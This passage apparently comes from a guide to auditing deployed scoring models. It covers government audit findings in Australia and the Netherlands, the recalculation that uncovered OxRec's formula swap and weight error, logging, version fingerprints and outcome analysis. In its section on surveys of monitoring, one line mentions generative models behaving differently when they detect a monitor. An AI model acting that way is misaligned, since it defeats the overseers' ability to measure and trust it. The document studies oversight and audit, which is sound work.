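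An older pair of models, which pick out doubtful claims for work-related expenses, had better records. The office reported "strike rates" for them of 97.86% and 99.60% as of July 2024. A strike rate is the share of closed cases in which the review led to a change in at least one claim, so it is a kind of precision. These high rates are hard to interpret. The office said it had set baselines before introducing the models in August 2021, but its regular reports did not compare the strike rates with them. If the old way of choosing cases had a strike rate of 96%, the models added little. Strike rates also do not cover the doubtful claims that the models missed.

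The office had no central, maintained list of its models, which was part of the difficulty. Its planning documents described collecting information about the models by hand as costly and slow, and noted that this made it hard to tell which models were working and which needed retraining or retiring. The office's internal auditors did not audit its overall adoption of AI between July 2022 and March 2024. In March 2022 they had reported giving advice on AI governance and identifying gaps in that governance, but the office could not find the advice when ANAO asked for it.

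The finding that drew the most attention was that, as of August 2024, 74% of the office's 43 models in production (about 32) had no completed data ethics assessment. The office had a written framework that required these assessments, but staff had not carried them out. This was a failure of operation, whereas the gaps in performance monitoring were mainly failures of design. Missing plans need to be written, but expanding a framework that staff already ignore will not necessarily make them follow it.

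During the audit, in May 2024, the office directed staff to introduce regular performance monitoring and six-monthly reviews, and in December it completed an ethics assessment for the work-expense models. ANAO lists these steps without saying that its audit prompted them, and it did not check whether the office had carried them out properly.

The larger remedy is a register of models with standard performance monitoring, which the office planned to have fully in place by December 2026. Its public statements this year do not show whether it will meet that date. In its AI transparency statement, updated in February 2026, the tax office (ATO) promises to monitor benefits and unintended consequences closely but does not mention the register. It also describes a standalone AI policy as coming soon, although it had told ANAO to expect one by December 2025. Watson (2026), the office's chief data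 officer, said in *Speech to Australian Government Data Summit* that the office should not deploy an AI system it cannot explain, defend or audit. Fish (2026), in *Second Commissioner Kirsten Fish's speech at the CPA Tax Forum 2026*, repeated the principle in August and reported that the office sent taxpayers more than 720,000 prompts to check a figure in 2024–25, protecting an estimated $62.5 million in revenue. Neither speech covers the monitoring project. Applied literally, the principle would count against deploying models like the 13 that had no technical measures of performance in 2024, unless the office has since developed some.

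### The Dutch Court of Audit

The Netherlands Court of Audit assessed nine algorithms in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), using a list of basic requirements that it had drawn up in 2021 in consultation with government organisations. It chose algorithms in current use that affected many citizens or businesses or carried a high risk, and it included both simple and complex ones. One of the nine just helps to send traffic fines to the right address, so the results are not only about machine learning.

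Three of the nine algorithms met all the requirements. The other six included the police's Criminality Anticipation System, which forecasts where and when incidents are likely, and which the police did not check for bias. The National Office for Identity Data used an algorithm to judge the quality of passport photographs. It had outsourced the algorithm's development and management without agreeing who was responsible for what. Because the office could not verify for itself that the judgements were correct, an auditor would fail that arrangement on its design, without checking any photographs.

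Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. This undermines the rest of the evidence, because a clean sample from a log means much less if an unknown number of people can alter a threshold or edit that log. The problem is common outside the Netherlands too. According to ANAO's *Interim report key financial controls of major entities 2025–26*, 71% of the findings from that round of audits concerned IT controls.

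After the 2022 audit, the Dutch state secretary for digitisation promised to work through the shortcomings with the organisations and report to parliament. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit widened its scope and asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they were using or had used. They listed 433, of which 167 were still experiments. For 35% of the systems in use, the organisations did not know whether the system was meeting expectations. In some cases they had never set a goal to compare the results with. For more than half of their systems, they said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks.

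In 2022 the auditors assessed the algorithms themselves, but they examined only nine, chosen partly for their risk, so the results cannot be generalised to the whole government. The 2024 inventory is much broader but relies on self-reporting by organisations. The 35% is probably an underestimate, because it counts only the organisations that admitted to not knowing. Some of the others may have relied on a favourable impression rather than good measurements. The answers about abandoned systems give some reason to suspect this. Organisations rated 82 of 141 terminated systems as having performed as expected or better, but said they had stopped using them for reasons such as a lack of capacity for further development.

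### Surveys of monitoring practice

The NIST report on monitoring is a survey of expert opinion. Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025, with specialists from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts, and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme, and the report does the same with excerpts from the papers. Besides functionality monitoring, the report has five categories:

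- operational monitoring, of whether the service stays up across its infrastructure
- human factors monitoring, of how people and the system interact
- security monitoring, of attacks and misuse
- compliance monitoring, of whether the system follows laws and standards
- monitoring of large-scale impacts on people's wellbeing.

Some obstacles apply to all six. Practitioners lack trusted standards for monitoring methods, and they often cannot see inside vendors' systems. The technology changes faster than the procedures for monitoring it. Monitoring costs money, needs experts who are hard to hire, and brings in revenue only if customers are willing to pay for it. For functionality in particular, participants had more trouble with how to measure it than with what to measure. They had little reliable outcome data to compare outputs with, and found it hard to set baselines and decide how large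 a deviation should trigger a review.

These obstacles match those the Australian and Dutch auditors found, which is some reason to think that they are widespread. The report cannot show how widespread they are, because it counts remarks and papers rather than organisations, and people who attend a workshop on monitoring presumably care more about it than most. It also focuses mainly on generative AI, so some of the problems it covers, such as models that behave differently when they detect a monitor, have little bearing on a tax office's risk scores.

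There is also little evidence that monitoring tools catch real faults. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources, 78 of which present a monitoring approach or tool. Of those 78, 45 include no formal evaluation, 24 describe tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine describe an evaluation in live production. For generative AI, the evidence comes mostly from practitioners' publications and vendors' claims. None of the 94 sources covers a whole production system, from the incoming data to the decisions that people make with the output. Most concentrate on the model itself, although a fault may well start in a data feed. A review by Andersen and colleagues, which Naveed and colleagues summarise, found little empirical evidence on performance monitoring in healthcare and little practical guidance.

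An auditor should give an organisation limited credit for having bought a well-known monitoring product, and should check whether the product has ever caught a fault. A logged case in which it flagged a real fault and staff then fixed it is better evidence than the vendor's marketing material. If the product has never raised an alert, either the model has been stable or the monitor is not working, and the auditor cannot tell which from the log alone.

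### What the logs have to contain

Most of these tests depend on logs that somebody decided to keep months or years earlier. For a model that scores individual cases, an auditor needs at least the following.

| Record | What the auditor cannot do without it |
|---|---|
| The inputs, as the model received them | Re-run a case, or look for drift |
| The score, the threshold and the model version | Tell which version and setting led to a decision |
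| What the staff member decided | Separate the model's errors from those of its users |
| The outcome and its date | Calculate precision or recall |
| Each alert and the response to it | Test the operation of monitoring |
| Each change, with its date, reason and approver | Connect a shift in performance with its cause |

The records also need a shared case number. Without one, a tax office that keeps scores in one system and inspectors' findings in another might be unable to match them, even if both sets of records are complete. Matching gets harder as systems spread over more machines and suppliers, and participants in the NIST workshops named logging across distributed infrastructure as an obstacle.

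Logs about people are personal data, so keeping all of them indefinitely is also a problem. Privacy law or promises to business customers may prevent an organisation from sharing them with an outside auditor. The organisation can partly address this by deciding in advance which fields an auditor will need and replacing names with codes. It should also keep the records for longer than the interval between audits, which may exceed the EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs.

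There is no good overall figure for how often such records are missing, but the individual findings show gaps. Testing documentation was largely missing at the American tax agency, and ANAO found poor records of key decisions throughout its audit. In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) examined what the code recorded in 85 machine-learning projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, all chosen because they showed some concern for privacy, fairness, explainability or security. Developers commonly logged measures of performance such as prediction error, but not measures of fairness between groups, the settings that determine how strongly a system protects privacy, or the contribution of each input to a prediction.

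This finding is stronger because the study selected projects whose developers had already thought about such issues. However, the study examined public code repositories, and an organisation that runs the code, such as a tax office, may add its own logging. Of 5,733 calls to specialised software libraries, 89.3% concerned privacy and 2.1% concerned fairness, but a single project can make thousands of calls, so the percentages do not show how many projects took either issue seriously. Foalem and colleagues also surveyed practitioners about which measures a log should contain. They received 22 replies, a response rate of 0.8%. These replies can provide suggestions, but there are too few to describe the profession.

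### Where this evidence can mislead

Much of the evidence here comes from the organisation under review. One participant in the NIST workshops asked, "How do we trust internal compliance monitoring when there are many compliance failures?" The Australian tax office, for example, had more than 2,000 staff using approved generative AI tools, and by December 2024 it knew of six breaches of its policy on them, all reported by the employees who had committed them. The office probably had no other way of finding out about breaches, though it is possible that only six people broke the rules.

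An auditor can rely less on self-reporting by checking some of the answers. The list of systems is a good place to start, because a model missing from it will not turn up in any sample. IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run* covers a 2026 audit in New South Wales, Australia. All ten agencies audited kept a register of their AI, but the registers omitted some of the AI in use. An auditor may be able to find missing systems through purchase records, server logs and conversations with staff.

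Risk labels are harder to trust. High-risk systems will carry extra duties under the EU's AI Act, and the Dutch auditors concluded that this gives government organisations an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. The organisations had labelled most of their systems "minimal risk". Many probably belong there, since about two-thirds mainly serve internal processes such as converting speech to text. But the label also determines how closely a system is checked, so one wrongly labelled as minimal risk is likely to get the least monitoring. Outsiders have little chance to challenge a label, because only 5% of the 433 systems appeared in the public register. An auditor can draw a random sample of systems with the lowest label and reclassify them according to what they do. A system labelled as minimal risk that ranks benefit applicants for investigation would be an audit finding, even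 before the auditor tests any model.

An organisation can also follow its monitoring plan perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. If the invented tax office's plan had named AUC as its measure, the owner would have received a report of 0.87 every month, signed it and filed it on time, even after precision had collapsed. An auditor testing whether this control operated would have found all twelve monthly reports and no failures. The fault is in the control's design, and checking that the plan is complete would not reveal it.

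Even the right measure gives misleading results if the numbers used to calculate it are wrong. If the software applies a formula incorrectly, the log will contain thousands of wrong scores, each with its date, its version number and the name of the official who relied on it. To find such an error, someone has to recalculate the scores, as inspectors did with the Dutch probation service's risk-scoring software.

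## Recalculating what the deployed software computes

In a recalculation, the auditor works out a model's outputs independently and compares them with the outputs the software produced in use. If a model only adds up weighted answers, a laptop can recalculate millions of cases in minutes. Recalculating the outputs of a large neural network may require the organisation's own hardware.

### How to recalculate a score

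The auditor needs the specification (the formulas, weights and definitions that the model should use), the source code, its version history, and the logged inputs and outputs. The specification should come from as close to the model's origin as possible, such as the developers' scientific paper. If someone at the organisation copied a formula wrongly into the design document and the programmers followed that document, comparing the code with it will not reveal the error.

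Next, the auditor produces a second set of outputs. Re-running the organisation's code on the logged inputs shows whether the logged scores came from that code, but it won't reveal a wrong formula, because the code will repeat the error. To check whether the code is correct, the auditor writes a new version from the specification, without looking at the organisation's code, and runs the same inputs through it.

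The auditor then compares the two sets of scores case by case, allowing for rounding. Comparing averages isn't enough, because they will match even if the software scores half the cases five points too high and the other half five points too low. The pattern of the differences usually indicates the cause.

| Where the outputs differ | Likely cause | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| For everyone in one group, in the same direction | Wrong formula for the group | The code that selects the formula |
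| Only for people with one characteristic | Wrong weight | The list of weights |
| Only where an answer was blank | Different handling of missing answers | The code that prepares the inputs |
| Only after a certain date | An update or a changed data feed | The version history |

To confirm a cause, the auditor puts the suspected error into the fresh version. If its outputs now match the logged ones, that error explains the differences. If some differences remain, there is at least one more error. The version history then shows when each error entered the software and who approved the change. The auditor also tests each rule on its own, because two errors can cancel each other out.

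A test on a developer's machine can miss such errors, because it runs the developer's copy of the formula on data the developer has prepared. Suppose the invented tax office trained its model on annual incomes, but its online form asks for monthly income. The model passes every test before release and then treats a salary of $4,000 a month as $4,000 a year. Recalculating from the logged number would not reveal this either, because the software computes the correct score for an income of 4,000. The auditor has to trace a sample of inputs back to the form and check that each question collects the same information as the training data.

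Without logged cases, an auditor can still run the model on invented ones. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, did this with a model that scored welfare recipients, using profiles such as a mother struggling financially and a migrant man in crowded housing. Scores rose as they added these traits, and rose further when the person was also young and spoke poor Dutch. The journalists had no data on the model's accuracy for different groups, so they could show who got higher scores but not whether those scores were justified.

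### Three errors in the Dutch probation software

OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool, estimates the chance that a suspect or convicted person will reoffend within one or two years. It gives separate figures for any offence and for violent offences. A Dutch probation officer answers 13 questions about factors such as age, earlier convictions, income and drug misuse. The software adds up the weights of the answers and converts the total into a probability. For any reoffending within two years, a probability below 30% counts as low risk and one of 50% or more as high. For violent reoffending, the limits are 10% and 30%. In 2023 and 2024, the three Dutch probation organisations used OxRec about 43,500 times a year and included the results in reports for prosecutors and judges.

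The Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) examined the tool between January and October 2025 and published its findings on 12 February 2026 in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"). Its inspectors read the source code and functional design, interviewed IT staff, took the correct formulas from the scientific papers behind the model, and found three errors.

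| Part of the software | What it should do | What it did | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of formula | Use one formula for detained people and another for everyone else | Swapped the two formulas | Too low for detained people, too high for others |
| Six-month rule | Count everyone in detention as detained | Counted people detained for less than six months as not detained | None, because of the swap |
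| Weight for drug misuse, any reoffending | 0.571 | 0.512 | Too low for people who misuse drugs |

The inspectors established from the version history, code and design that all three errors had been there since the service started using OxRec in 2018. They also found that the service had too few software tests to catch them. Calculating the scores of one detained person and one non-detained person by hand would probably have exposed the swap.

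The six-month rule had no effect because the swap cancelled out its error. The software wrongly classed someone detained for four months as not detained, and the swap then gave that person the formula for detained people, which was the right one. Repairing only the swap would therefore make the software underestimate this group's risk. The probation service repaired the swap in autumn 2025. In its account of the repairs, the justice ministry mentions "some adjustments" but does not specify the six-month rule. If that rule was still in place, people with short detentions got the wrong formula from then until the service stopped using the tool.

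The wrong drug weight looks trivial, but it can change a person's category. OxRec is a Cox model, a standard statistical method for estimating how soon an event will happen. In its usual form,

risk = 1 − S^exp(score)

where S is the share of people with a score of zero who do not reoffend within the period. A weight that is too low by 0.059 divides the exponent by about 1.06. Leaving aside the later adjustment for the Netherlands, a drug user with a correct risk of 51% would get about 49%, and the report to the judge would say "medium" instead of "high".

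The inspectors also checked three simpler tools that the service uses for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. They found no errors in that code, but the software did not calculate the combined score that the manuals call for when staff use more than one of these tools.

### What the figure of 21% measures

To estimate how much the errors mattered, the inspectors generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. They calculated the result for each combination twice, once with the published formulas and weights, adjusted for the Netherlands, and once as the probation software did. The second calculation included the software errors and left out two variables from the original model, migration background and severe mental illness.

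| Risk category from the probation software | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the correct category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

Swapping the formulas for detained and non-detained people changed the category of about 21% of the combinations for any reoffending and about 6% for violent reoffending. The second figure is lower because the two formulas differ less for violent offences.

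These are percentages of combinations, not of people. The inspectorate describes counting each combination once and does not mention weighting by how often it occurs. A common profile, such as a young unmarried man with a short sentence, therefore counts as much as one that a probation officer may never see. Half of the combinations describe women, but women made up only 6% of the prisoners and 12% of the people on probation in the Dutch validation study.

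Weighting profiles by how common they are can change the result greatly. If a tool has only four possible profiles and an error changes the category of one, the error affects 25% of profiles. It could affect 2% of people or 60%, depending on how many real cases have that profile. For OxRec, the share of real cases in the wrong category could be well below or well above 21%, so the simulation does not support multiplying 21% by 43,500 to estimate about 9,000 wrong categories a year.

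The direction of the errors is uncertain for the same reason. The software underestimated the risk of any reoffending in 75% of the combinations, but the swap raised estimates for people who were not in detention. If they make up a larger share of the real caseload than of the simulation, overestimates may have been more common in practice than in the table.

Most press coverage omitted this distinction. Security Management's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* gives the share as about a quarter of all probation advice, and DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reports that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time". The DutchNews.nl phrase is also misleading because the inspectors compared the software with the intended formula and did not check who went on to reoffend.

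The way OxRec handles migration background helps explain the inspectorate's statement that it never gave a correct prediction. The service left out migration background because using it would have been discriminatory, but the developers did not retrain the model without it. Instead, the service gives everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners in the original data had one. Since a person either has a migration background or does not, every individual's score differs from the original model's, even where the three software errors have no effect, though many of these differences are tiny.

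Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, disputes the size of the problem. In NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026), he describes a simulation of 100,000 people in which the average difference in predicted risk was about 1%. This may be compatible with the inspectors' results. For any reoffending, their underestimates averaged 4.9 percentage points and their overestimates, in the other 25% of combinations, averaged 6.2. If the two are allowed to offset each other, the average error is about 2 points:

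0.75 × 4.9 − 0.25 × 6.2 ≈ 2.1

If they are added together instead, the average is about 5 points. For violent reoffending, it is below 1 point either way. It is unclear from Fazel's figure which average he used and which type of reoffending he meant. Even when the average is small, the errors can be large for some people, and the largest in the inspectors' simulation exceeded 15 points.

If the probation service still has the answers that officers entered, it could settle much of this by running several years of real cases through the corrected software and counting how many change category. This would measure the effect of the three software errors, but not of the missing question about severe mental illness, because officers had nowhere to record the answer.

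### Why a published validation missed the errors

OxRec had been through more scientific testing than many tools that governments use. Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, followed 15,401 people in the Netherlands from 2011–2012 for two years. They took the predictors from data that criminal justice agencies routinely collected, and the outcomes from official criminal registers. The study tested the formula on cases from years before the probation service had the software, so it could not reveal a programming error in that software. Fazel says the original developers had no part in the local implementation.

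According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, an entry last changed in December 2025, the validation "is currently being repeated". If the researchers again calculate the scores themselves, they will again be testing the formula rather than the software. To test the software, they need the scores it stored.

Even with those scores, they could miss the swap if they looked only at AUC, which depends on ranking alone. If the two formulas differ only in how high a probability they give for the same total, swapping them leaves the AUC within each group unchanged. A calibration check would show the problem, because detained people would reoffend more often than predicted.

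In a note of 13 February 2026, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (2026) judged it plausible, based on earlier studies and impact assessments, that Ritax, a risk tool for young people, did not have OxRec's problems. Such studies may be good evidence about the model, but they are weak evidence about the code unless somebody checked that too.

There were, however, reasons for caution about the method in the validation results. OxRec's AUC was 0.68 in the Netherlands, down from 0.75 in Sweden. The developers had fitted the weights to 37,100 Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, but the probation service also uses the tool for people who have never been in prison and for suspects whom no court has convicted. Eleven of the 13 variables have different definitions in the Netherlands. For example, the original model counted people as employed if they did at least four hours of paid work a month,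 but Dutch officers also count volunteering and looking after children. Fazel and colleagues suggested that the different definitions and populations may have contributed to the weaker performance.

Fazel rejects the criticism that the tool relies on old Swedish data, because the developers revised it for the Netherlands. The original version greatly overestimated Dutch reoffending, so they multiplied all predictions by a constant factor to correct the average. But the weights of the individual answers still come from the Swedish data. If volunteering protects people from reoffending less than paid work does, a constant factor cannot correct for that.

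The other omitted variable is severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The Dutch validation data had no information on it, so the calculation assumes that nobody has it. Fazel expects this to have little effect, since no more than 3% of people in comparable samples have such a condition. That is a fair point about the average, but the tool underestimates the risk for nearly everyone in that 3%, and those errors can be large. The inspectors argue that the developers should have retrained the model after dropping a variable, because all the weights depend on one another.

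### The suspension and the unknown effect on sentences

The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid told the probation organisations' boards about its first findings in July 2025. The organisations stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. State secretary Van Bruggen (2026) explained to parliament in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering* that staff first needed new working arrangements. The delay is understandable for a tool that staff had to complete in every case, but officers kept using OxRec for about seven months after the warning, for part of that time with the swap still in place. The register entry from December describes the tool's safeguards at length but does not mention the errors.

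Probation staff now assess the risk of reoffending without OxRec, using measures such as a second officer's review of the advice. In the government's formal response, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid promises a full check of the software before the probation service uses OxRec again. The service will also investigate whether the neighbourhood score and income variables lead to indirect discrimination. Van Bruggen expected to report on progress in autumn 2026.

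An auditor can recalculate OxRec's scores whether or not it counts as AI under the EU's AI Act, which is disputed. In its report, the inspectorate considers OxRec a high-risk AI system, while the probation service argued that it is not AI because it does not keep learning in use. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening*, reject the service's argument because the Act does not require a system to keep learning. They find the inspectorate's reasoning convincing at first sight but have reservations, because in a Cox model people choose the variables and the structure, and the algorithm only estimates the weights.

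The inspectors did not examine whether the errors changed any advice, or how prosecutors and courts weighed that advice. Their other findings suggest that the tool had some influence. Staff saw OxRec's result immediately before entering their own judgement, and the two agreed in 78% of cases. A training podcast told staff that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. The inspectors also found 97 published court rulings that referred to an OxRec estimate. These findings do not show how often a different score would have changed the advice, because an officer who agreed with OxRec might have reached the same conclusion without it.

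Jessica Westerik, a director of the probation service, said on Dutch television that she could not rule out that the errors had led to people leaving prison too early or receiving longer sentences, but thought this very unlikely. The ministry says nobody can now establish whether the errors changed the advice, because nobody can reconstruct an officer's judgement afterwards. If so, there is also little basis for calling the effect very unlikely. The service could at least identify the people whose category was wrong, if it kept the answers, and review the files in which the officer cited OxRec as a reason.

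### Confirming which version ran

A recalculation applies only to the version that the auditor examined. If the organisation has changed the software since then, or runs different versions at different offices, the result may not apply to the scores people received. Auditors usually start with the version numbers in the logs, but a programmer can change a weight and forget to update the version number.

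A file fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is harder to get wrong. A standard program calculates this short code from the contents of a file, and changing 0.571 to 0.512 anywhere in the file produces a completely different code. The auditor can calculate the fingerprint of the version examined and compare it with that of the file on the live server in seconds. If the fingerprints match, the files are identical for all practical purposes.

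The fingerprint has to cover everything that affects the score, including the thresholds, the settings and the code that prepares the inputs. At the probation service, two of the three errors concerned which formula the software applied to whom, so a fingerprint of the list of weights alone would have missed any change there. A fingerprint describes the software only at the moment it is calculated, so the software should record one every time it starts, in a log that the organisation's own staff cannot edit. An unchanged fingerprint does not show that the software is right, since the OxRec code could have had the same one since 2018 and been wrong throughout.

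Auditors can also test past scores by running the examined version on a random sample of logged inputs and comparing the results with the logged scores. This reveals that a different version was used only if the two versions give different outputs for some of the sampled cases. As with a clean sample of alerts, a sample with no differences leaves some doubt. If another version would have changed 2% of scores, a sample of 150 would still show no differences about 5% of the time. With a small scoring model, the auditor can re-run every case instead of sampling. Language models' outputs vary from run to run, so testers compare them statistically.

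All these methods require access to the model or trust in the organisation's records. A cryptographic proof can reduce that need. The organisation publishes a commitment, which is a code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It then supplies a proof with each output, showing that the output came from those weights and the stated input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model. This would suit a vendor that wants to keep its model secret from a customer's auditor.

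Producing the proof takes far more computing than producing the output. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that their method could prove one run of a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. The computing required has probably fallen since then. At 15 minutes per proof, a service that answers a million questions a day would need more than 10,000 machines running around the clock to prove every answer. Proving a random sample of one in a thousand would take about eleven machines. The auditor would have to choose the sample after the service had given its answers. Otherwise, the operator could run the approved model only for the answers it expected to prove. For a model as small as OxRec, the calculation is so short that the computing needed for a proof would hardly be an obstacle.

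An inspectorate with legal access to the code and logs has little need for such proofs, because comparing fingerprints and re-running the software take less work and check most of the same things. A proof would not have exposed OxRec's errors either. If the probation service had committed to its software in 2018, every proof since then would have been valid, because the software was applying its formula as programmed, even though the formula was wrong.

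## Comparing predictions with outcomes

Recalculation can confirm that the probation software applies OxRec's formula correctly, but not that people with a predicted risk of 40% go on to reoffend about 40% of the time. To check that, the auditor has to compare predictions with what happened, which the Federal Reserve calls outcomes analysis. This comparison gives the most direct evidence of whether a model works, although the outcomes themselves can be misleading.

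### Setting up the comparison

The auditor writes down the period and the population before seeing any results. The population should include every case the model was supposed to handle, even those it never scored. For example, a large hospital installed software that looks for blood clots in the lungs on scans doctors ordered for other reasons. According to *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography*, the software's recall was 65.6% on the scans it analysed. But it skipped 21.3% of the eligible scans, and its recall over all eligible scans was 60.0%.

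The auditor then uses the case number to match each logged score to its outcome. The auditor should use the scores that the software stored at the time, not calculate new ones as researchers did in the published validation of OxRec. The auditor also removes any score recorded after the event. If a model raises a patient's score for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) because a doctor has just ordered antibiotics, the score reflects what the doctor already suspected. Cases without a matching outcome should be examined separately, since patients who moved to another hospital, for instance, may have been sicker than the rest.

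Some models make many predictions about one person. A sepsis model that updates its score every 15 minutes produces almost 300 scores during a three-day stay. The auditor can check whether any score triggered an alert before the patient developed sepsis, or whether each score correctly predicted if sepsis would develop in the next few hours. The results can differ widely, so the auditor should choose the check that matches how staff use the alerts.

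The last step is to compare the model's performance in use with the performance claimed at approval. The comparison is fair only if both figures use the same definition of the outcome, the same time window and the same way of counting.

### Telling errors from chance

Suppose that 1,000 people each had a predicted risk of 20%, and that 260 of them had the outcome. The model predicted 200. Even if the model were right, the number would vary by chance, with a standard error of

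√(1,000 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 12.6

Chance could easily produce an excess of up to about 25. The actual excess of 60 is 4.7 standard errors, which chance would produce only a few times in a million, so the model underestimates this group's risk.

This assumes 1,000 separate people. If the model had instead scored 250 people four times each, the standard error could be twice as large, and the evidence would be much weaker. In very large samples, a difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter. Among 100,000 people with a predicted risk of 20%, 20,400 outcomes would be more than three standard errors above the expected 20,000, but a risk of 20.4% instead of 20% would rarely change a decision. The auditor therefore needs the organisation's written tolerance as well as the statistical test.

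Recall is harder to measure because only the positive cases count towards it. To measure a recall of 80% to within 5 percentage points, at 95% confidence, an auditor needs

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 246 positive cases

If 2% of cases are positive, finding 246 positives takes about 12,300 cases with known outcomes. At the invented tax office, 2% of claims have been faulty since it put the warning on its form. At $100 per inspection, the office would have to spend $1.23 million to establish that its recall is between 75% and 85%. For a margin of 10 points either way, it would need only 62 faulty claims, or about 3,100 inspections.

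The auditor needs 246 positive cases for each group reported on separately. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested a sepsis model at three hospitals around Boston (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026). Recall was 67% for patients over 69 but 35% for those under 34. The younger group had only 54 cases of sepsis, so its true recall could be between about 25% and 50%, which is still clearly lower than the older group's.

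The AUC, however, was higher for the younger group (0.87) than for the older one (0.75). The model was good at ranking young patients by risk, but few of those with sepsis reached the single alert threshold that the researchers applied to everyone. An auditor who compared only the AUCs would have concluded that the model served young patients better.

### Outcomes that arrive late

A hospital knows within three days whether a patient went to intensive care, but it may wait two months for a confirmed diagnosis. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults. The easiest mistake is to count open cases as negatives. Suppose a bank predicts default within 24 months and checks all the loans it made in the past 24 months. If defaults come at a steady pace, only about half will have happened by the time of the check, so an accurate model will appear to predict about twice as many defaults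 as occur.

The auditor can avoid this by using only cases whose window has closed. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, did so for a model that predicts hospital admission or death among American veterans. They took each veteran's last score in December and counted outcomes over the next 90 days. The drawback is that the results describe the past. An auditor who visits the bank in December 2026 can judge only loans made before December 2024.

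An auditor can sometimes use an earlier event in place of the final outcome, such as three missed payments in place of a default. The auditor should use older loans to check how often three missed payments led to default, and repeat the check from time to time, because a change in how the bank treats late payers could mean that missed payments no longer predict default.

Auditors may not need to wait for outcomes if the correct answer is already visible in the data. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) checked a Google model that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, using a random sample of 4,537 from more than 600,000 screened patients. For severe disease, recall was 97.0% and specificity was 96.4%. The model graded the severe cases it missed as moderate, so the study put clinically important misses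 at 0%. Some of the study's authors work for Google, but an independent auditor could use the same design, which gave a precise result from less than 1% of the patients.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

When a lender refuses a loan, there is no repayment outcome to compare with the prediction. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) uses records of 1,347,681 loans from 2007 to 2018, about 20% of which ended in default. Because these records include only loans that were granted, they can't show how many good customers the lender wrongly turned away.

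Missing outcomes also distort the AUC. In the original table for the invented tax office, the AUC over all 1,000 claims is 0.87. If inspectors checked only the 170 flagged claims, an auditor would calculate an AUC of 0.76, because the many sound claims that the model correctly placed in the low band would be missing. An auditor who compared 0.76 with the 0.87 from approval would wrongly report that the model's performance had declined.

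The best remedy is to inspect a random sample of the claims the model didn't flag. Suppose the office receives 100,000 claims a year at its original fault rate. It inspects the 17,000 flagged claims and finds 8,000 faults. It also inspects a random 1,000 of the other 83,000 and finds 24 faults. At that rate, the model missed about 2,000 faults in total, which gives an estimated recall of 80%. Because 24 is a small number, the true recall could be between about 73% and 86%. Inspecting the sample costs $100,000 and recovers $14,400, so an office might be reluctant to do it.

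A bank could similarly grant loans to a small random share of the applicants its model would refuse, but it would lose money on many of them. A cheaper option is to check credit records to see how refused applicants repaid other lenders, although this leaves out everyone who found no other lender. Statisticians can also estimate the missing outcomes from accepted applicants with similar data. This assumes the two groups are alike in every way that affects repayment, which is doubtful if loan officers turned people down for reasons they did not record.

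### Outcomes that the model changes

Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 80 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment. Staff treat all 100, and the treatment saves half of the 80. Only 40 deteriorate, so the model's apparent precision is 40%, although its true precision is 80%. If another 20 patients whom the model didn't flag also deteriorate, its true recall is 80 out of 100, or 80%, but the recall calculated from the records is 40 out of 60, or 67%.

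Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When the share of patients who received treatment rose by 16 percentage points, measured precision was about 65% below its true value and measured recall about 40% below. A hospital that took such figures at face value might switch off a model that scored poorly because the treatment it prompted was saving lives.

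They propose a correction, which in simple terms is

true precision = apparent precision + (outcomes prevented ÷ cases flagged)

In the example, the correction gives 40% + 40 ÷ 100 = 80%, which is the correct precision. Nobody observes the 40 prevented outcomes, so the correction estimates them from the effect of the treatment and from how many more patients have received it since the model was introduced. An auditor who estimated only 20 prevented outcomes would get a precision of 60%.

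The method worked well in simulations, but it needs data on everything that influences both the treatment and the outcome. Nobody can fully test whether the data are complete. The method also assumes that staff respond only to alerts and that the model makes one prediction per patient, so it can't be used for sepsis models that update their predictions every 15 minutes.

If staff respond only to alerts, the model does not change the treatment of unflagged patients, so the share of them who deteriorate needs no correction under these assumptions.

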